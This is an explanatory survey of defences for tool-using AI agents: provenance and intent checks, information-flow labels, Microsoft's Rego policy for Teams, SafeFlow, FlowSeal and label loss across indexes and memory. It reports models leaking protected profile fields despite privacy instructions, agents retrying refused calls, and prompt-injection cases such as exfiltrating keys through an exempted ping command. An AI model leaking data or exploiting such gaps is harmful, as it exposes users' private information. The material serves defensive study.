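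SARA kept the attack success rate at or below 0.63 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which has more tasks that depend on information found along the way. With GPT-4o-mini, removing No-History-Promotion raised the rate from 0.06 to 0.65 per cent on AgentDojo and from 0.17 to 0.75 per cent on AgentDyn. Removing the veto on unsupported arguments raised the rates more, to 2.49 and 2.73 per cent. SARA roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

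SARA's weak point is the trigger for its full review. The review starts only after the model that reads the tool results detects a proposed action in them, and that model has to read the attacker's text. A false entry in a company directory contains no proposed action, so it wouldn't start a review.

The table gives the AgentDojo results for the four systems that limit calls in this way. The last column is the fall in the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

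| System | Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Fall in tasks completed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PACE | gpt-5.6-luna | 100.0% | 8.1% | 1.7 points |
| PACE | Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.0% | 2.9 points |
| ToolFence | Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0.0% | 2.0 points |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% | 7.2 points |
| AgentCap | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| SARA | GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 0.06% | 5.8 points |

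The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the models and attacks differ. PACE's figures are for the most successful group of attacks, while ToolFence's are averages over six kinds of attack. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off, which may have made the undefended agent easier to attack.

### Private fields in a permitted call

A tool call can go to the right recipient but include data that recipient should not receive. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that are allowed to read a user's profile but not to pass it on for the current task. They asked five DeepSeek and Claude models to draft a product offer by filling in the arguments of a tool call. The context contained an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and in most sessions a memo claimed that the tool needed these details.

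Each model went through 24 sessions, which combined six levels of pressure from the memo with four levels of privacy instruction. The prompt told the model to restrict its use of the profile in 90 of the 120 sessions, but the model still copied at least one protected value into the arguments in 40 of those 90. The strictest instruction, which explicitly took priority over the memo, reduced the rate to 27 per cent. Under that instruction, both DeepSeek models stopped leaking, but all three Claude models still leaked at least once. The researchers captured the arguments locally, so the test measures what the models tried to send.

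Their monitor decides whether a piece of data $d$ from source $s$ may enter argument field $f$ of a call with purpose $p$ and destination $r$:

$$\text{allow}(s, d, p, r, f)$$

The application gets the destination and permitted fields from the tool's registration, the purpose from the current task, and the source of each protected item from the record attached to that item in the context. Because these are the application's own records, a memo that calls a field "mandatory" doesn't change whether the field may be sent. A customer's occupation might be allowed in a support request and forbidden in a call to a marketing service, even if the agent may use both tools.

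The monitor searches the arguments for exact copies of protected values and for the results of conversions that the developer has registered. If the application converts an income of $175,000 into the category "premium", the monitor can block that word in a marketing call. It would miss a paraphrase or an unregistered conversion.

Dong and colleagues have so far only checked that the monitor follows its rules. It blocked all 12 forbidden calls in one check, and in another it blocked all nine forbidden calls and allowed all three permitted ones. Both checks replayed prepared calls with complete provenance and without a live model, so they don't show how many leaks the monitor would catch in use.

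### Trusted values that the user never authorized

The strongest objection to relying on provenance is that a value can come from the right source and still be wrong. In an AgentDojo banking task, ToolFence wrongly accepted five proposed payments because the user's request named the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) points to a similar limit in AuthGraph, which checks whether each argument came from the expected tool. The check passes even if an attacker has altered the data inside that tool.

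An agent can choose the wrong recipient even without an attacker. In Ameur and colleagues' example, a user says "Send the Q3 summary to my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A provenance check accepts the address because the directory is a trusted source. An outdated directory or an old email thread can cause the same mistake. Ameur and colleagues call such values "trusted-but-unauthorized".

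IntentFlow therefore requires two things of each argument $a$ with value $v$:

$$\text{IntentAuthorizes}(v, a, I) \;\land\; \text{ProvenanceAllowed}(v, \text{role}(a), P)$$

$I$ is a list of what the user authorized, such as the action, recipient and file, and $P$ is the policy on sources. In normal use, a language model would extract the list from the request. A hand-written directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into an address, and a similar registry covers servers. IntentFlow blocks the legal team's address because it is neither on the list nor in the request. Before the call runs, IntentFlow checks a digital fingerprint of the approved arguments, so nobody can swap them after approval.

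Ameur and colleagues tested this on 200 synthetic attacks, each paired with a harmless version of the same task. A second set had 50 harmless tasks and 50 attacks in which every wrong value came from trusted material. The stricter version of IntentFlow adds the server registry and rules for database commands, and blocks anything it can't resolve.

| Check | Successful attacks out of 200 | Successful attacks with trusted values, out of 50 | Harmless tasks blocked in the second set, out of 50 |
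|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Provenance only | 101 | 50 | 0 |
| User's intent only | 74 | 2 | 0 |
| Value must appear word for word in the request | 74 | 0 | 16 |
| IntentFlow, basic | 48 | 11 | 0 |
| IntentFlow, strict | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the intent check and the stricter rules reduced attack success from 50.5 to 12.0 per cent on the first set. On the second set, provenance alone stopped no attacks. The word-for-word rule, Ameur and colleagues' simplified version of CaMeL, stopped them all but also rejected requests that referred to a person or server by a familiar name.

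The 12 per cent depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark contains. The strict version stopped all 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments and all 34 on database queries. The 24 successful attacks put hostile text into email subjects, event descriptions or file contents, where the rules allow text from documents. The figure would be higher if the benchmark had more attacks of this kind, and zero if it had none.

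The results also suggest that tracking provenance blocks few attacks that checking intent would miss. Checking intent alone stopped every attack on recipients, participants, file paths and server addresses. Ameur and colleagues estimate that provenance was responsible for blocking at most 16 of the 200 attacks, all of them on attachments and dates. The tests used a perfect list of what the user wanted, so provenance may have to stop more attacks when the list is wrong or incomplete.

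In a live test, GPT-4o-mini proposed a corrupted call in 17 of 110 attacks. The IntentFlow mediator blocked all 17 and let 48 of 50 harmless tasks through.

IntentFlow's matching rule accepts any value that appears in the request, even as a fragment or in a different role. If a user asks the agent to read one file and write to another, the rule also accepts the first file's path as the write destination, so the agent could overwrite that file.

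### What a deployment has to supply

In the main tests, Ameur and colleagues gave IntentFlow three things that a real application has to produce: the correct list of what the user wanted, the benchmark's record of which documents contained injections, and a hand-written table of argument roles.

When they extracted the user's intent with GPT-4o-mini on the first set's 400 tasks, none of IntentFlow's decisions changed. They warn that this shows only that the tasks were easy in this respect, since IntentFlow's other rules may have hidden extraction errors. A mistake in the list could block the right recipient or authorize the wrong one. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) limits wrongful authorization by letting an extracted intent only narrow the permissions an application already has. A bad extraction can't give the agent a new tool, but it can still permit a payment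 the user never requested if the agent is already allowed to make payments.

The least realistic assumption is that the documents containing injections are already known. In a further test, Ameur and colleagues embedded outside text in trusted documents without flagging it, and checking provenance alone stopped none of the 40 attacks. The strict version of IntentFlow stopped all of them because it also compared the values with the user's intent and checked the database commands. Developers should therefore label outside text as untrusted whether or not it looks like an attack.

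The roles matter most, because they determine which arguments get the strict check. When Ameur and colleagues inferred them automatically for 150 arguments from six outside connectors, they missed 25.9 per cent of the authority-bearing ones. For a tool with two such arguments, if the errors were independent, the chance of leaving at least one unprotected would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.259)^2 \approx 0.45$$

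An attacker who finds such a gap can use it on every call until somebody corrects the role. PACT's automatic method assigned 87.1 per cent of roles correctly on 20 real tools and identified 77.4 per cent of origins. These figures count all kinds of error, so they don't measure how often PACT would leave a recipient unprotected. Neither paper's accuracy is good enough for a bank transfer. Ameur and colleagues haven't tested IntentFlow with extracted intent and inferred roles together, so its 12 per cent figure isn't a reliable forecast for a product.

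For an agent with a few dozen tools, a developer can avoid most of this by writing each argument's role by hand next to the tool's definition. Automatic inference can suggest roles, but an argument that nobody has reviewed should be treated as authority-bearing. This default will block some harmless calls, but treating the argument as content would silently remove the protection. An agent that can install any tool from a public marketplace is harder to secure this way, because somebody has to review each new tool before the agent uses it for anything consequential.

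Even perfect roles aren't enough when the user leaves the choice to the agent. *Standing, Not Truth* describes a request to add a software package to a project. The package's name can only come from a catalogue, so a rule that requires the user to supply it makes the task impossible. The application can instead show the user the chosen value before the call runs. In one test, IntentFlow completed only 14 of 30 harmless requests when it blocked every server address it couldn't resolve. It completed 28 when it referred those cases to the user, but the test assumed that the user always answered correctly.

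## What should happen when a source or destination changes or a rule is broken?

When a check fails, an application can ask the user, as IntentFlow does with addresses it can't resolve, or abort the run, as in the formal loop that Costa and colleagues define. It can also allow the call and log it, block only that call, withdraw some tools for the rest of the session, hide the data from the main model, or return an error so that the model tries another way.

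Each response has a drawback. Logging a violation doesn't interrupt anyone, but it can't bring back data that has already left. Blocking a call is safe but ends some legitimate tasks. Returning an error message helps if there is another way to do the task, but the agent may not recognize when there is none. Kolluri and colleagues found that in most failed runs the agent kept proposing calls that the policy had refused. The application should therefore limit the number of attempts, then stop or ask the user.

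### Events that call for a response

The first event in many sessions is the arrival of untrusted text. If the task doesn't depend on the text's content, hiding it from the agent does little harm. If the agent has to read it, the application can either withdraw the tools for payments, deletions and messages or leave them available and check each call. Withdrawing them keeps the agent from proposing calls that will fail, but it also prevents the user from approving an exception.

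Unusually, once Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, has read one hidden text without the user's endorsement, the application reveals all the others, because the context is already untrusted and further hiding would not avoid any approvals. That is correct about approvals, but it also exposes the model to every other injection in the store, and those can still distort the agent's answer or a call that the policy permits.

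A new recipient is usually harmless, since people often write to someone for the first time. If the data is public, the application can allow the message and log it. If the data is confidential and the recipient isn't permitted to read it, the application should ask the user, unless the user named that recipient before the agent read anything untrusted.

A new member in a channel is easier to miss because the channel's address stays the same, so checking the address against a list of approved destinations won't detect the change. The application has to look up the members each time it posts. Even then, the check covers only current members, and someone who joins later may be able to read the old messages.

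Users often can't tell who runs the server at an unfamiliar web address. The agent can look for another site first. If the application still has to ask the user, it should show what data the request would send, as Safe Url's warning does.

A changed tool definition needs a different response, because FIDES and Prudentia both treat tool definitions as trusted. In Microsoft's extension of MCP, a server can send its own policy with a tool's definition. Microsoft also suggests using MCP's existing hints, for example by always allowing a tool whose server describes it as read-only and closed to the outside world. A server could then loosen the check on its own tool by changing those hints. The application can prevent this by storing a digital fingerprint of each developer-approved definition and suspending the tool if the fingerprint changes. A user in the middle of a task is badly placed to review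 the new version.

### Microsoft's policy for a Teams channel

Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages governs an agent that posts to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat service. The policy is in Rego, a language for writing rules that software can evaluate. The policy engine receives the proposed call with its labels and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". Line by line, the policy does the following:

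1. It sets the default decision to "deny", in case no later rule produces one.
2. It defines three short functions that return "allow", "deny" or "ask" together with a message.
3. It reads the label of the whole call and records whether the context is trusted.
4. It reads the confidentiality label of the message text, which lists the permitted readers.
5. It asks the Teams server for the channel's current members.
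6. It turns the members and the readers into two sets and subtracts one from the other.
7. It writes a warning that lists the user IDs of everyone who would gain access.
8. It goes through the possible decisions in order and returns the first whose condition is true.

The subtraction in the sixth step gives

$$\text{missing} = \text{Members} \setminus \text{Readers}$$

The engine can allow the message because the context is trusted, allow it because `missing` is empty, ask the user, or deny it. Suppose Alex, Priya and Marco are in the channel and the message draws on an email that only Alex and Priya may read. In an untrusted context, `missing` contains Marco, so the engine asks Alex. In a trusted context, the engine allows the message without comparing the channel's members with the people who may read the email.

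In normal use the policy never reaches its final "deny", because the condition for asking is that `missing` has zero or more elements, which is true of every set. Changing "zero or more" to "more than zero" would not help, because the second and third decisions together would still cover every possible size. A user can therefore approve any message, however confidential. The policy could still reach "deny" if an error in building the warning left the rule with no result. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, the documentation for Rego, gives an example of a rule that produces no result because its message refers to a missing value.

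A failed member lookup may be more serious. In Rego, an expression that refers to an undefined value is itself undefined, and a set gains an element only when the conditions for adding it are true. If the lookup failed and left the member list undefined, the set of members would be empty. `missing` would then be empty too, and the engine would allow the message as if every member were permitted to read it. If the list were incomplete, the engine could overlook an unauthorised member in the same way. Microsoft does not specify how its extension reports a failed lookup, so the failure may stop the evaluation before this happens. A developer can remove the doubt by requiring at least one member before the policy allows or asks. The final "deny", which currently has no effect, would then apply when the set of members is empty.

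A missing list of readers has the opposite effect, because the engine treats it as an empty set, counts every member as missing from it, and requires the user's approval. The label "public" would probably have the same effect, because it is a word and not a list of users. The user would then have to approve text that anyone may read, unless Microsoft's label function converts the word first.

### Why release depends on a trusted context

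The first of those decisions is robust declassification, which treats a release as intentional if it was chosen in a trusted context. Once a stranger's text is in the context, the application can't assume the release is intentional, even if the user asked the agent to share something. A web page might make the agent attach a different document. The attacker would then be choosing what to release, although the user's request would appear to justify it.

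In an untrusted context, an injection can still trigger the question to the user. Protection then depends on the user's answer, so it is weaker than a rule that compares readers and recipients. However, an attacker can't suppress the question. Kolluri and colleagues explain that in Prudentia the label check, rather than the model, determines when to ask.

The assumption about a trusted context can also be wrong. Suppose Alex asks the agent to post a confidential plan in the team's channel, which a contractor joined yesterday. Because the context is trusted, the policy doesn't compare the channel's members with the plan's permitted readers, and the contractor sees the plan. Alex meant to share it with the team but didn't know the contractor was in the channel. A cautious developer could run the comparison in trusted contexts too, and have the agent ask the user to confirm only when the channel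 has gained a member since the user last posted there.

### Rules about sequences of actions

Some dangers depend on the order of events. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024) describes a security analyser from Invariant Labs that checks an agent's whole history before each tool call. This history, called a trace, lists user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool results in order. A rule uses variables to stand for entries in the trace and sets conditions on them. The analyser reports an error if any entries meet all the conditions.

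Rules can use an arrow to express order:

$$a \to b \iff \exists\, i < j \text{ such that } t_i = a \text{ and } t_j = b$$

The arrow means only that $a$ came before $b$, not that $b$ contains data from $a$. This makes the tracking coarse, because it includes every earlier event.

One rule prevents leaks through link previews. It reports an error if the agent has read a Google document or spreadsheet and then proposes a Slack message with previews turned on. The agent can satisfy the rule by sending the same message with previews turned off. An error message works well in cases like this because the agent has an alternative, which the message can include. The rule also applies when the spreadsheet is harmless, but then only the preview is lost.

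Fixed rules can contain mistakes that are easy to overlook. One example rule is meant to stop an agent from emailing anyone except a document's owner after reading personal information in it. As printed, it does the reverse and reports an error when the recipient is the owner. Another rule is meant to block certain code after a visit to an unsafe site, but its pattern matches addresses that begin with `trusted.com`. An analyser would enforce both mistakes on every run. Developers should test each rule on at least one call it should block and one it should allow.

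Balunović and colleagues report case studies but no success rates. Some of their rules use classifiers, for example to recognise personal information, and these rules are only as reliable as their classifiers. The approach combines well with labels, and Costa and colleagues point out that their loop could keep the labelled history and check it with rules of this kind.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to several agents working together. One agent may read a password file, a second may rewrite the text and a third may email it, and each step can look harmless by itself. SafeFlow lets low-risk steps run but holds back outgoing messages, privileged commands and destructive changes until it has assembled the whole workflow. It releases a held action only if the task needs it, the target is authorised and no forbidden path leads to it, such as one from a password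 to an outside address.

Dai and colleagues tested this on 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks, mostly with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a 2025 model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. GuardAgent, which uses a second model to review the agent's actions, was the best of the three alternatives in the first test.

| Test | No defence | GuardAgent | SafeFlow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original tasks | 69.3 | 27.5 | 12.7 |
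| Most effective jailbreak wording | 85.5 | 40.2 | 32.3 |
| Attacks adapted to hide the flow, average | 85.9 | 40.2 | 22.7 |

SafeFlow wrongly stopped 4.6 to 7.2 per cent of harmless tasks, depending on the benchmark. It added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to harmful tasks.

More than a fifth of the adapted attacks succeeded because SafeFlow's labels come partly from a language model. Ordinary code applies the rules, and the model can't cancel a label. But if the model doesn't label a password file as sensitive, or the log lacks a link between two steps, the code can't detect the violation. Increasing the number of labels from four to 14 lowered the attack success rate from 22.1 to 8.9 per cent but raised false alarms from 5.4 to 7.4 per cent.

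SafeFlow's results are also hard to compare with those of FIDES, because the harmful instruction in SafeFlow's tests may come from the user. In one worked example, the user asks the agents to extract a token from a configuration file and email it to the user. SafeFlow blocks this request, but the trusted-action policy would allow it if the file was trusted.

Holding an action can also stall the workflow. If a later step needs a supplier's reply to an email, the workflow can't reach that step while the email is on hold. Checking labels when the email is sent avoids this delay, as long as the sending agent has received the labels from all the other agents.

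### Alerts based on unusual behaviour

An application could also learn what an agent normally does and raise an alert when it does something different, such as sending ten messages in a minute or contacting a country for the first time. This might catch attacks that the rules don't cover, but there is little evidence on how well it works for agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions GUARDIAN, a system that learns to detect anomalies and excludes suspicious agents from later rounds of a shared task, but the paper gives no detection rates.

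Rarity is a problem for any such detector. Suppose one outgoing message in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. The share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.009$$

Fewer than one alert in a hundred would point to an attack, so if the application asked the user about every alert, nearly all the questions would be unnecessary.

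*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes another advantage of fixed rules. If a developer narrows the set of permitted actions, everything that was forbidden before stays forbidden. A retrained detector, however, may miss something the old version caught. A detector's alerts are more useful for choosing which logged sessions an investigator should read than for deciding whether a tool call may run.

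### Asking the user

Human approval is the usual safeguard in current products, but people who see many approval requests may begin to approve them without reading, which researchers call confirmation fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues cite studies from 2011 and 2016 as evidence, but both predate today's agents. Microsoft also warns that constant approvals erode vigilance, though neither it nor Kolluri and colleagues measured the effect. The effect is plausible, but how often people approve a malicious call from an agent remains an open question.

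Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals each design needed across all the AgentDojo tasks that an agent completed. With o3-mini, a 2025 model, an agent that asked before every consequential call needed 48.2 approvals on average. Label checks reduced this to 32.4, FIDES to 18.8, and Prudentia to about 17.

The difference between FIDES and Prudentia was larger with o4-mini. FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and completed 75.7 per cent of the 97 tasks, or one approval for every two completed tasks. Prudentia needed 19.2 and completed 73.2 per cent, or about one for every four. Prudentia needed fewer partly because it lets the agent choose between asking the user to endorse a text and reading it without endorsement. Asking is unnecessary if no consequential call will follow.

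Approval requests add up quickly when each click counts as a consequential action. In WASP's browser tasks, the ordinary agent needed between 1 and 3.65 approvals per task, and Prudentia needed none.

These figures measure workload, not safety, because the researchers assumed that the user would approve every call in a harmless run and stop every malicious one. If users do tire of approving calls, asking them less often should also improve their decisions, but the tests can't confirm that. Some approvals are still needed even with label checks. A model can misread a request without any attacker, and a company may require a person to sign off certain payments regardless of the labels.

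Developers can also weaken security by exempting tools that seem harmless in order to reduce approval questions. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but it let `ping` run without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a prompt injection used this exception to send out access keys inside a domain name lookup. If the developer had registered `ping` as a sink, a label check would have treated the keys as private regardless of which command carried them.

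The content of an approval request also matters. When a call breaks a rule, Microsoft's Agent Framework can show an approval request that names the tool and the label responsible. Microsoft admits that these approvals are coarse. A user who reads that the context is "untrusted" doesn't learn which email caused the problem or what could go wrong. The Teams policy's warning is more specific because it lists the people who would gain access, but it identifies them by long user IDs.

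Microsoft suggests that dialogs show where untrusted data came from, what data the user is about to share and with whom. In Alex's case, the dialog could explain that the reply to Marco draws on Priya's email about quarterly sales, which Marco isn't allowed to read. It could offer to send the reply, remove the figures or cancel. The application should write the explanation from its own records, because an injection may have influenced the model's account. Kolluri and colleagues warn that an attacker might also manipulate what the dialog displays. For instance, the sender writes an email's subject line, so the dialog should mark it as a quotation.

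### Releasing data without asking

A language model could answer the question in the user's place. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called FlowSeal that does this. It addresses outsiders who obtain private data through ordinary requests, without prompt injection. For example, an outsider may ask an agent to complete its part of a shared page, and the agent fills in a patient's diagnosis without recognising the task as a request for private information.

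FlowSeal intercepts every outgoing tool call with ordinary code. The code allows messages to recipients the data's owner trusts and stops messages to blocked recipients. For any other recipient, it sends the protected records and the proposed message, but not the conversation, to a separate model. That model returns only "safe" or "blocked", because an explanation could reveal something about the records.

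Under three attacks of this kind, defences that relied on prompts leaked 13 to 90 per cent of the sensitive items, while FlowSeal leaked 0.5 to 2.3 per cent. It completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best of the other defences. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, it reduced leaks under one attack from 34.7 per cent to zero.

Shim and colleagues also replaced the checker's answers with fixed ones, using the shared-page attack. All the figures are percentages.

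| Version of FlowSeal | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.5 | 72.4 |
| Checker always answers "blocked" | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Checker always answers "safe" | 24.9 | 79.4 |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4 | 81.2 |

Intercepting calls gave little protection when the checker approved everything, so most of the protection came from the model's judgement. That judgement also made the system usable. When the checker blocked everything, the agent completed no tasks, partly because every recipient in the test was unknown and the data owners ignored all requests for permission.

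FlowSeal was less successful when sharing was appropriate. In a separate test where the owners agreed to every request, it delivered 32.7 per cent of the records, while the other defences delivered 61 to 86 per cent. Its agent often didn't ask for permission. Automatic release therefore reduced the number of questions partly by leaving legitimate work undone.

The researchers excluded prompt injection from their tests, arguing that newer models resist it better. But an attacker who can influence the outgoing message could also insert text that misleads the checker. Their proof of confidentiality doesn't rule this out, since it holds only if the checker never wrongly answers "safe".

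Shim and colleagues also state that their attacks would work against FIDES because its language model performs all policy enforcement. Their description of the enforcement is incorrect. Costa and colleagues describe the FIDES policy engine as separate from the model, and it decides deterministically whether each call may run. Unlike FIDES, FlowSeal lets a model decide whether to release data.

The second part is untested, because Shim and colleagues left FIDES out of their experiments. With correct labels, the shared-page attack should fail because the page would be untrusted and the outsider would not be among the diagnosis's permitted readers. The write would therefore break both basic policies, whether or not the model recognised the request as a privacy matter. The attack could succeed if the application passed the outsider's messages to the agent as the user's, since the context would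 then count as trusted. Once the agent had read a protected record, FIDES would also block many harmless replies to outsiders, which FlowSeal's checker can allow.

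## Why is the record hard to keep complete?

Suppose Priya writes a product launch plan that only she and Alex may read, and pastes in a paragraph from a supplier's website. The plan needs a confidentiality label naming its two readers and an integrity label of "untrusted", because the supplier wrote part of it. Over the next month, the company's search tool indexes the plan, an agent summarizes it and saves parts of it to memory, and a script copies it into an archive. The policy engine can check text from the plan at a sink only if each of these programs has passed the labels on.

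Small failure rates add up when a document passes through several programs. If seven programs in a row each kept the labels 98 per cent of the time, and their failures were independent, the labels would survive with probability $0.98^7 \approx 0.87$, so about one document in eight would lose them.

### Where the labels get lost

| Step | How the labels get lost | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | The index returns passages without the document's permissions | The document, version, readers and writers of each passage |
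| Summary | New text replaces the labelled text | The join of all the labels the model had in its context, and a reference to each item |
| Long-term memory | The context label disappears when the session ends | The label, sources and date of each memory |
| File on disk | The file system records an owner, not where the text came from | A label tied to one version of the file |
| Shell command | The command copies or compresses the file outside the agent | The labels of everything the command could read, attached to everything it could write |
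| Second agent | The message contains only text | The sender's label, which the receiving agent joins to its own |
| Third-party tool | The tool's operator keeps the data under its own rules | A record of what went to whom, and a result label that includes the labels of the arguments |

The record has to start early, and RAND's *Data Provenance* notes that tracking typically begins when a company first collects the data. The paper also lists hashes among the ways to verify a document. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, so it can show that a passage is the one the company indexed. The supplier's paragraph would still pass this check, because a hash doesn't show whether the text was trustworthy when it was indexed.

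Summaries can leave gaps in the record because they may not mention the documents behind them. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a research system that runs agents much as an operating system runs programs. For every model query, the system lists the stored items it considered. The list records whether each item went into the context, why, and whether it appeared word for word, condensed or cut short. An investigator could use this list to connect a vague summary to Priya's plan.

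Microsoft is considering relaxing labels when its Agent Framework summarizes a long conversation. That would reduce label creep, but summarizing the text doesn't make it trustworthy, because a model that has followed an injected instruction can repeat it in the summary.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, recommends storing each long-term memory item with its source, when it was written, its updates and later uses, any conflicts, and any event that made it invalid. The later uses matter when Priya withdraws the plan, because the application then has to find every memory derived from it. A tracker that drops its labels between sessions can't find them all, and it misses flows like those in NeuroTaint's memory tests.

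Files can get opposite labels depending on which tool opens them. In Microsoft's sample agent for sorting bug reports, the tool that reads repository files labels everything "trusted" and "private". GitHub's own server labels files from a public repository "untrusted" and "public". If another program saved a web page in the sample agent's folder, the agent's tool would label that page "trusted".

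Shell commands are harder to follow than files because one command can start other programs. Agent libOS checks the labels of data before it reaches the shell, but Zhang acknowledges that it can't control what happens afterwards. Agent libOS therefore offers a fixed set of operations for Git, the program that manages versions of code. An agent can send code only to servers already listed in the repository's settings, and Agent libOS checks the labels for each transfer. An agent that is also allowed to run another general-purpose program could still start Git through it and avoid the check.

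In Agent libOS, messages between agents keep their labels, and the receiving agent must be allowed to hold data with those labels. Alex's agent therefore can't remove the plan's restrictions by handing the plan to a helper.

The application can't record what an outside company does with the data it receives. If the agent sends the plan to a translation service, the application can put the plan's labels on the French text that comes back. But if the service keeps a copy and shows it to someone else, Alex's company will have no record of that, so the check before sending is the only protection.

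### Who assigns the labels

Labels come from the people who write a tool, run its server or configure the application, and any of them can get one wrong. GitHub's labelling code is public, so anyone can examine its rules and some of its early mistakes. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the code's documentation as of 18 May, explains that files in private repositories count as trusted because only collaborators can change them.

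This rule identifies who saved the text, but somebody else may have written it. Priya could save the supplier's paragraph in a private repository without noticing an instruction hidden in it. A disgruntled employee or an attacker with a stolen account could add one deliberately. In each case the file would be labeled "trusted", and the trusted-action policy would let it trigger a payment.

Microsoft's June post says that files and issues from private repositories are labeled "trusted", but the May version of GitHub's code labels issues "untrusted" in every repository, because an attacker may control their text. GitHub's rule is safer, since a company might, for example, automatically turn customers' emails into issues in a private repository.

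A server can also calculate a label wrongly. *Add ifc label for get_file_contents tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026), a proposed change to GitHub's server, describes how the server labels the files it returns. An early version labelled a file "public" if the server couldn't tell whether the repository was private. The developer corrected this before the change went in, and the server now returns such files without a label. A related change for searches at first labelled a result "public" if it mixed public and private repositories. A reviewer pointed out that anyone who reads the result must be entitled to read every private repository in it, so the developer reversed the rule.

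Leaving out the label is safe only if the client treats a missing label as unknown. A client that uses Agent Framework's default would treat an unlabelled private file as public, the same mistake GitHub had just fixed. gokhanarkan describes the label as "best-effort metadata, not security gating yet", a fair warning not to rely on it alone.

GitHub's code also labels an empty search result "public" because it contains no data from any repository. But if Alex's agent searches the private repositories for a company's name and finds nothing, the empty result reveals that no issue mentions the company. This is an implicit flow of one bit, which explicit secrecy would not rule out.

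Like any two-value label, GitHub's "private" label does not show which people may read the repository. According to the pkg.go.dev documentation, the client is expected to look up the actual readers when data is about to leave. The client therefore has to keep a record of which repositories the text came from.

### Documents with changing readers and writers

A shared document may have dozens of writers, and removing a writer's access does not remove what they wrote. An integrity label therefore has to cover everyone who could have edited the document up to the version the agent read, not just the current editors. If anyone with a link could edit the plan last week, last week's version is untrusted even if Priya has since locked it.

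A confidentiality label can also become outdated when access changes. If Marco could read the plan when the company indexed it but has since lost access, the label in the index still lists him as a reader. The system can catch this by looking up the current readers when data is about to leave, much as the Teams channel policy looks up the channel's current members.

The lookup can be wrong in the other direction, however. Suppose the plan contains a salary table, and Alex's agent reads it. Priya then deletes the table and shares the plan with Marco. A new lookup names Marco as a reader, but the agent's context still contains the salaries. The application should therefore release text only to people who could read the document both when the agent read it and when the text is about to be sent:

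$$R_{\text{allowed}} = R_{\text{read}} \cap R_{\text{now}}$$

Here $R_{\text{read}}$ is $\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\}$ and $R_{\text{now}}$ is $\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}, \text{Marco}\}$, so the rule excludes Marco. It will sometimes exclude people who should have access, such as a colleague who joined the project yesterday. The application can then ask Alex or start a new context with the current version of the plan.

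Approvals become outdated in the same way. In Agent libOS, permission to release sensitive data covers one recipient, one exact message and particular versions of its sources. It can be used only once, before a deadline. If Priya edits the plan after Alex approves a message based on it, Alex has to approve the message again.

### Microsoft's 2026 prototypes

Labels are lost between an agent and its tools unless both sides use a common format. Microsoft's format for MCP attaches labels to requests and results. A label on a field also applies to everything inside that field, and to any enclosing part of the message that has no label of its own. A tool that supports the labels can carry them over from its arguments to its result.

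The client still has to decide which servers' labels to trust, since a server could falsely label its own output "trusted". A cautious client would treat everything from an unreviewed server as untrusted, whatever label the server sends.

GitHub's server can attach labels to whole tool results if the user turns on an option. Few other servers do this, so Microsoft also published a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and an ordinary server and adds the labels. Microsoft built support for selected tools in Work IQ, its servers for mail, Teams and other office data. For every tool on a new server, a developer has to:

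1. define the format of the tool's output, so that the gateway knows which field is which;
2. write a Python function that works out the result's labels from the arguments;
3. write a policy for the tool or choose a built-in one.

An assistant with 40 tools could need up to 120 such pieces, and somebody has to update them when a tool changes. The labelling function is probably the hardest part, because its author has to know everything the tool reads.

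For developers who can't do this work, Microsoft suggests inferring labels from MCP's existing hints. The application assumes that all of a tool's arguments end up in its result. It labels the result "untrusted" if the tool reaches the outside world and "private" if the tool requires a login. A read-only tool that reaches the outside world may run only if all its arguments are public. These rules are quick to apply but miss some cases. For example, a tool that reads notes on Alex's laptop may need no login, so its output would not be labeled private.

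The experimental feature in GitHub Copilot CLI is narrower. When Microsoft described it in June, it enforced policies for only some of the tools on GitHub's MCP server and did not support other MCP servers. A user who also connected a mail server could not assume that the feature protected their mail.

Agent Framework's module is more general. It has been in the Python package since version 1.3.0, according to Microsoft's May announcement, and was still marked experimental. The documentation said a version for .NET, Microsoft's developer platform, was coming. A developer can label each item a tool returns, declare one integrity label for all of the tool's output, or let the output inherit the labels of the tool's arguments.

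The second and third options need care. A declaration for the whole tool overrides the labels of the arguments. If a database search tool is declared "trusted", its results are trusted even when a stranger's email supplied the search terms, which is contrary to the rule from Costa and colleagues. The documentation gives two different rules for a tool with no declaration. In one passage, the result inherits its arguments' labels, and in another, it is untrusted by default. If the user types in a web address and an undeclared tool fetches the page, the first rule makes the page trusted and the second makes it untrusted. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by labelling the output of every tool that fetches data.

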